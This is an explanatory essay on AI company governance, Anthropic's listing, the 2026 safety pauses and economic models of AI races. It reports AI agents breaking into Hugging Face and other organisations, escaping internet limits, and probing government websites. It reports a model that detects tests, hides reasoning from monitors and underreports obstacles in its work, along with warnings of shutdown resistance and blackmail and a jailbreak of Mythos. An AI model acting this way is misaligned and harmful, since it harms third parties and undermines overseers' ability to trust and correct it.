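The new share classes appear to have moved much of this power from investors to people inside the company. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on such matters through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This would protect the trust from impatient outside investors, but not from Anthropic's leaders if the staff sided with them in a dispute.

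### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that models could resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. If it used AI to build later models, flaws could pass from one to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe, which would leave victims to recover what they could from Anthropic.

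Anthropic also warned shareholders in the prospectus that safety could cost them money. Its structure might lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. As examples of what it had already sacrificed, Anthropic said it had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and had decided not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The second example is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because that decision also left more chips for improving Claude.

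However, thezvi thinks the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He sees automating AI research as central to Anthropic's plans, and the filing also lists it among its risk factors.

A company that sells shares can be liable for leaving out an important risk, so a long list of warnings is partly legal protection. Anthropic's warnings make it harder for investors to claim that the company misled them if it later delays a product, but they don't commit it to caution. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

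Investors bought the shares anyway. The offer price of $83 was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and on 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price, WGCU reported. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. Their remaining stakes were worth about $23 billion each at the close, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each founder $2.3 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces what they personally stand to lose, but they may still want the shares they give away to be worth as much as possible.

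### OpenAI and the five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could accept investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to maximize investors' profits.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, many of them held valuable shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return.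 He returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote it. But it couldn't make the staff stay, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Money may not have been the main reason employees threatened to leave, since many trusted Altman and the board had barely explained its decision.

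A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis therefore doesn't show that investors overturned a safety decision, but it suggests that a board would struggle to enforce one that the staff opposed.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. The company's trust at least has a formal role that investors know about. But its directors would still need the cooperation of employees, whose shares are now worth far more than they were in 2023.

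### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's limit on returns made it harder to raise the large sums it wanted. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met several conditions. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to stop a release.

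On paper, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's. If a delay would cost shareholders $3 billion but protect the public from a small risk, Anthropic's directors may weigh the loss against the protection. OpenAI's directors must ignore the shareholders' loss, though they could still argue that the mission needs the money. Public officials can also enforce the agreement without owning shares. But when the change took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

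The conditions may not last. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted by Fortune wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued over its move away from its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had brought his claims too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict removed a threat to the new structure but didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to its donors.

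### Do investors get their way in the end?

Some critics think a company's charter makes little difference, because investors decide which developers can afford to stay at the frontier. A developer needs billions of dollars for chips, and investors prefer the company that promises the highest return. If a board gives up too much profit, the next funding round will be smaller and its best researchers may leave for a richer rival. Companies that put safety first would then fall behind, even if nobody sued them or changed their rules.

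A developer can also justify commercial decisions as part of its mission. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The founders may be right, but Anthropic could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any release that keeps it competitive.

OpenAI's history supports the critics. The company limited investors' returns when it needed a few billion dollars and removed the limit when it needed hundreds of billions. Anthropic's listing is evidence against the critics, since investors paid more than $100 billion for its shares after it warned them that it might put its mission first. But Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly, and it hadn't yet asked investors to give up much. Holding back an important model when growth is slow and the company needs more money would be a harder test of their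 patience.

### Whom do founders answer to?

Founders often keep control through shares with extra votes. A founder who owns 10% of a company has about 53% of the votes if each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through such shares, and Musk controls SpaceX in a similar way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

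Their supporters argue that this lets founders ignore a bad quarter and work on projects that take years. It could also let them refuse to release a dangerous model, since angry shareholders could not remove them. But the votes protect a founder's careless decisions as well as careful ones. At Meta, some shareholders wanted more caution than the founder did. For years the company resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, The Straits Times noted, before it agreed to its huge settlement with the states.

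A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which is a check on the founders that Zuckerberg doesn't face. The founders also have to agree among themselves. But they can sell shares, up to a limit in their rules, without losing any of their 50.1% of the vote, while Zuckerberg's votes depend much more directly on the shares he keeps. If Anthropic's founders and staff can overrule the trust, their own judgement is still the main protection against commercial pressure.

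### Shareholders who also live with the harm

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders care about more than profit. Critics of investors and defenders of founders both tend to assume otherwise. Milton Friedman had argued that companies should make money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if shareholders can repair the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. One of their examples is a shop that sells high-capacity ammunition magazines. Its shareholders can't use their dividends to undo a mass shooting, so those who care about the victims may want the shop to stop selling the magazines.

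When shareholders vote on a company's decisions, even a weak concern for outsiders can change the result. Suppose a safety test would cost a company $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm to outsiders. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $10. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote for the test as long as preventing $50 million of harm was worth more than $10 to her.

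A shareholder who would vote for the test might still sell her shares to a bidder who planned to cancel it. The bidder could pay a little more for each share because the company would be more profitable without the test. Her own decision to sell would hardly affect whether the bid succeeded, so she might as well take the money. If everyone reasoned this way, the bid would succeed even though most shareholders would have voted for the test. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". It is an argument for protecting a company from takeovers, as Anthropic does, while giving its shareholders more say over its policies, which Anthropic doesn't.

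Shareholders can also have a selfish reason to want safety. Suppose a pension fund has 5% of its money in one AI developer. Skipping tests would raise the developer's value by 10%, but add a 2% chance of a disaster that would halve the value of everything the fund owns. The fund would gain 0.5% from the higher share price and lose about 1% in expected damage. A founder with all their money in the developer would gain 10% and lose about 1%. The fund should therefore oppose skipping the tests, while the founder has a financial reason to skip them.

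Delaware law doesn't require directors to consider the rest of a shareholder's investments. Meta shareholder James McRitchie argued that the company's directors should consider the harm their decisions did to other companies in investors' portfolios. In 2024 a judge dismissed his case, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company.

A share price is also a poor guide to the worst risks. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi observed that both would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who feared this outcome couldn't profit by selling the shares beforehand, because nobody would be alive to use the money. The price could therefore stay high even if many investors thought the danger was real.

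The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds, which buy shares across the whole market, could account for up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026, Khaleej Times reported. These funds closely resemble the diversified shareholder in the example. But they compete for customers mainly by charging low fees, which leaves them little money to study each company's safety. They also can't outvote Anthropic's founders. To press for more safety, they could ask a court to enforce the company's public purpose, since a large fund would easily hold the $2 million in shares that Delaware requires.

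## What have AI developers done when safety and speed conflicted?

Company law lets directors give up revenue for safety, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each did so more than once. But both companies had also weakened safety promises, and sometimes cited their rivals as the reason.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

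Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it the promised share. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Altman accepted that the company had a lot more to do. Leike had blamed products in general and didn't mention any rival. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but Fortune's account supports his complaint.

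The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

### Less time for testing

Some of OpenAI's testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting less than a week with a new model, o3, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

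Automation can run known tests faster, so less time doesn't always mean less testing. But people need time to discover dangers that nobody has written a test for. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Other developers published safety information late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a short initial account of its safety tests. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and didn't publish an account of its tests until August. Both companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would be open about how they managed severe risks.

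Competition also affected which research OpenAI funded. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that ten current and former employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this and said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power. The dispute was mainly about research in general, but Andrea Vallone, one of the people who left the company, had worked on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress.

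### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, paraphrases the clause as permission to cut corners when somebody else does, but this leaves out its conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the danger, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

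The clause follows the logic of the two-developer game, in which one developer's care prevents less harm once the other is going fast. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI's safeguards protect fewer people.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is a weak limit, though. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 50% and still have the stronger safeguards. It would have to argue that the change added little to overall risk, but OpenAI itself would judge that argument. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could relax their safeguards.

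Anthropic had included a similar provision in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer created a serious risk without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, made a much stronger promise. The company committed, regardless of what other companies did, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

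Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing AI development if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic committed instead to publishing plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. According to the policy, if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

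This is the clearest of these cases of a developer changing a safety promise because of its rivals. Anthropic's argument could still be right, because in the race models one developer's pause may only let a less careful rival win. But the new promise binds Anthropic mainly when keeping it carries little risk of losing the race. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a developer with a long lead can be careful even without such a promise.

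*What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* (Eadicicco and Goldman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon threatened that same week to cancel a $200 million contract and blacklist Anthropic unless it dropped its restrictions on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused. It was willing to lose a large customer over a principle, even as it relaxed a rule that could have made it fall behind its competitors.

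In June, Anthropic repeated that slowing down alone could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on, The Statesman reported in *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI development everywhere at once. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

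Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused them of gambling with people's lives.

### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic dropped its pledge in the same month that it first had its Mythos-class models, which it didn't sell widely because of their hacking abilities. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, while the company built stronger safeguards. In October, Amodei wrote on X, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

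In reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. One was its filter against biological weapons, which he said is so strict that rivals use it as a selling point against Anthropic. Amodei was defending his own record, and nobody outside Anthropic has published an estimate of what the decisions cost.

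The restriction gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. In July, organisations disclosed about 2,500 serious software vulnerabilities, roughly five times the monthly record from before Mythos, according to Emberson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but it is unclear from the count how many of the flaws Mythos found or how many owners had fixed their systems. The defenders' advantage was temporary. By October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws.

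Days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more heavily guarded version, Fable 5, the American government placed export controls on both, and the company shut off access. Masnick (2026) wrote that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance* suggested that Anthropic had praised its precautions so highly that officials were surprised when somebody defeated them. The shutdown cost Anthropic sales, but the government had forced it, so it wasn't a voluntary sacrifice.

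### OpenAI slows down

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when their agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt at that level until the safeguards are good enough.

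OpenAI gave both reasons when it announced on 18 August that it had slowed down (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and resumed it ten days after the announcement. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

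OpenAI's new safety monitoring may slow its work more than the pause. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all of a developer's work and the developer had no spare chips, work that used to take 100 hours would take 120. Over a year, the developer would lose as much work as it would by stopping completely for nearly nine weeks. OpenAI's actual loss depends on how much of its work it monitors, but the monitoring continues to use computing power long after a pause ends.

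OpenAI's rivals didn't join the pause. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need for one, although its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It attributed the break-ins to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: they could reason their way into bad decisions, and they would do harm to finish a narrow task.

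OpenAI began to sell GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. "At this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority," its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. But Rodriguez says that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She also says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. A developer can't easily show that its safeguards meet a standard if the model behaves differently when tested, and the framework left OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards did.

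### The model OpenAI withdrew and the one it sold

OpenAI had another failure within three weeks when, on 20 September, an agent got around limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused almost all activity in which its most capable models could operate tools such as a web browser, whether in training, testing or use. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI resumed training only after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

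On 28 September it emerged that OpenAI had also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Customers never saw these faults, so OpenAI could expect little credit from them for its decision.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Not having the model may have contributed to OpenAI's revenue shortfall that autumn, but so could many other things.

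OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company announced a 20% price cut and advertised that the model beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave mixed results. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what its makers intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

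OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 to fix a set of problems, including how the model described its work to users. It then released a more capable model, GPT-6.2, with some warning signs that had become worse, including a worse result than GPT-6 on a closely related measure. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, since the published comparison is with GPT-6. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI itself. OpenAI added monitoring for this, but thezvi doubts it would be enough when it mattered most.

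### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, will start in January instead of November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wrote that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company will wait longer if progress on safety is too slow.

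While it delays a computer run by six weeks, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company is also training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Smaller experiments continue, so the delay will set its research back by less than six weeks.

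Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company moving twice as fast would get about 77% further in a year than it had the year before, even if the delay stopped all its progress for six weeks.

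Outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and nobody will see the day training begins. It also argues that the announcement wasn't new. The October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have brought lawsuits, so even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic still released the products that brought in revenue that autumn, although it was holding back general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

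Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds had to buy them because MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at the close. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution, though it does suggest that they didn't consider a six-week delay very costly. Other critics suspect that the warnings help to promote the company. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis noting that Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially for its listing.

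OpenAI replied to Amodei within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, and developers would raise those limits as safety methods improved. They also wrote that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence rather than build it if that meant humans would lose control. Like Amodei, who asked Congress for binding rules, they wanted the whole industry to act, because if only one company were careful, it would lose to competitors that ignored the risks.

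thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions a different promise. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. That is the weakness of the policy Anthropic adopted in February too, since both leave the company to decide whether the danger is serious enough.

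### What made developers stop

By the end of November 2026, the two companies had made six notable decisions to slow down or withhold a model that year:

| Decision | Immediate reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos-class models to partners | The models' hacking skills | About four months |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Attack on Hugging Face and early test results for Astra | Two weeks |
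| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses most work in which its top models use tools | Agents that evaded limits or probed government websites | Less than two months |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Replaced in less than two months |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No single incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

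Three of the six followed directly from incidents, and five came after the attack on Hugging Face. The developers acted much faster than Microsoft or the social media companies had, and in response to less damage. But they strengthened their test environments only after their models had broken into other people's computers. Some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests.

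An incident also makes it easier to pause. Customers, journalists and politicians were already alarmed, so OpenAI could expect some credit for stopping and more criticism for carrying on. A developer that finds a danger privately has no such outside pressure to pause, so GPT-6.1 Astra and the restriction of Mythos are better evidence of voluntary caution than the pauses in August and September.

A list of public cases leaves out the harm that companies concealed and the releases they delayed without telling anyone. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU. Without the newspaper's questions, Google's record might have looked cleaner than those of developers that reported their own failures.

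It is hardest to tell how competition changed these decisions. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, but nobody can observe what it would have done without Anthropic and Google close behind. It might have waited six months or still decided that two weeks was enough. Developers' explanations help a little. Anthropic named its competitors when it dropped its pledge, and OpenAI referred to competitors in its framework. But a company can use its rivals as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway.

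The delays disprove the simplest version of the race argument, that a developer can never slow down alone without falling behind. Both companies slowed down while their rivals carried on, and both were still among the leading developers at the end of the year. But the delays lasted weeks or months, and no frontier developer has yet given up its competitive position for the sake of safety.

### Safety's share of computing power

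Anthropic has published one of the few figures on how much of their resources developers devote to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI.

Anthropic calls the figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. It also cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). But the figures cover one week, and Anthropic decided which projects counted as safety. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements, and expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down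 together (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

Anthropic's 6% is close to the 5% that Gan assumed in his model of an AI race, although his figure was a share of all computing power and Anthropic counted only research. It is far below the 20% OpenAI once promised Leike's team, but that was a share of a much smaller total. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring isn't comparable either, because it covers watching models at work rather than research.

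Doing more safety research doesn't have to slow a developer much. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research computing power from 6% to 12%, capability research would lose about 6% of its computing power. That is equivalent to stopping capability research for a little over three weeks a year, about half the delay Anthropic announced in November. The company might lack the researchers or ideas to use the extra chips well, but computing power alone doesn't explain why the share is so low.

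### Ratings and inspections

In December 2025 a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute graded AI developers on safety. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.AI got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. In July 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI also gave companies low scores for how well they manage risk. Anthropic came first with 35%, narrowly ahead of OpenAI.

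The institute's campaigning may explain its demanding standards, but not why some companies scored much better than others. The companies with the best grades also published the most, which may be partly because a panel can read a safety framework but can't see whether a manager overruled the testers. The grades also predate Anthropic's weaker pause policy, which would lower its score, and the delays of 2026, which would raise it.

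People inside a company can see more than outsiders can. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was moving because the company let it examine internal data. In September Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators, who are outside experts, check its safety practice with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. By December both had let evaluators in, but thezvi reported that neither was giving them the full access it had promised. The companies had trade secrets, and protecting them while giving evaluators access was expensive.

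## What would change the incentives?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to slow down and when to start again. A more lasting change would have to alter the reasons developers hurry. They expect their rivals to press on, stand to gain a lot by finishing first and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Promises, agreements and common rules can change what rivals do. Liability raises the cost of causing harm, and changes to the market can alter how much first place is worth and how many companies compete for it.

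### When one developer slows down

A single company might be able to slow a race. According to UChicago Harris, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one developer convincingly commits to more safety work and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the developers better off.

Gan estimates that restraint by one developer has a small effect. If one of the three developers in his main scenario cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule made all three cut to 0.06%, it would fall to about 6%, so one developer's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would.

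Most of that gain comes from the cautious developer's own models. Each developer accounts for a third of the danger, so by Gan's formula the probability would fall to 61% even if the rivals ignored the cut. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by only another four percentage points.

The two models differ in how a cautious developer uses the resources it diverts from speed. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, the developer spends them on safety, so it becomes safer as well as slower. In Gan's model, safety research stays at 5% of computing power and the rest goes to customers, so restraint gives more time but no extra safety work.

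A commitment to slow down is most likely to work in a race between two companies. When one developer slows down slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down too. But in a race of three or more, an extra month's lead also improves a rival's odds of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, a lone rival always slows a little. Two rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without it, and with three rivals the threshold rises to eight times.

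A promise to slow down must also be convincing. In Gan's scenario, a developer that had promised to keep to the slow pace would gain by breaking its promise. Anthropic's pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did lasted less than two and a half years. OpenAI's pause in September didn't stop Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

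### When two developers can stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

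Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival made no progress. The firm will carry on while the risk of disaster is below 3% a month and stop once it is higher. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither will go past this point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

Even so, the firms may go too far. If both are advancing, a month's work might raise each firm's profits by only 1%, while both could be running a risk of nearly 3% a month. Good information prevents an endless race in this model, but the firms may still stop later than they would like.

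In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same economists model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Suppose racing adds 20% a year to a firm's profits, and a rival's racing takes away 16%. Safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm, and AI is dangerous only when it gets ahead of that research. Profits then grow by 4% a year if both firms race, or by 2% if both slow to the pace of safety research. Slowing down together lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points, but slowing down alone lowers it by 10.

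If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, those two costs determine the outcome. If the risk is below 2% a year, the firms can't sustain the safe pace. If it is above 10%, even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while, so an endless race isn't stable. Between 2% and 10%, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are stable, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in part of the two-developer game. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it moved at three-quarters of racing speed, the two limits would fall to 1% and 5%.

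### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company may discover too late that a rival has broken an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that secretly races builds a lead that its rival can't take back. If discovery takes six months, and a firm doing safety research advances at half the speed of one that races, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

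An agreement can survive a longer delay in detecting cheating when the danger is greater, because cheating is less tempting. In the example above, suppose firms discount future profits by 10% a year. If the risk is 3% a year, the formulas imply that both firms can keep to the safe pace if each discovers the other's progress within about 19 months. If the risk is 2.2%, the limit falls to less than four months.

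The firms in *Racing to Ruin* face a similar problem. If news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news prevents this, but each firm would then prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, both always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm has less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first.

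These results seem to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that a race became more dangerous when teams knew one another's capabilities, but the teams in their model chose a safety level once and couldn't respond to what the others did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use information about their rivals to reward restraint and punish cheating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds both effects. Verification slows the race while the technology is under development, but makes the final stage, when one developer is about to break away, less stable.

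Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting what developers are doing before a release. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to check training methods as well as finished models, and to report incidents. But an agreement would work only if rivals learned enough from those reports to know whether the company was complying. If evaluators may speak only to the company's board, they can improve its safety practice but can't reassure its competitors.

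### The antitrust obstacle

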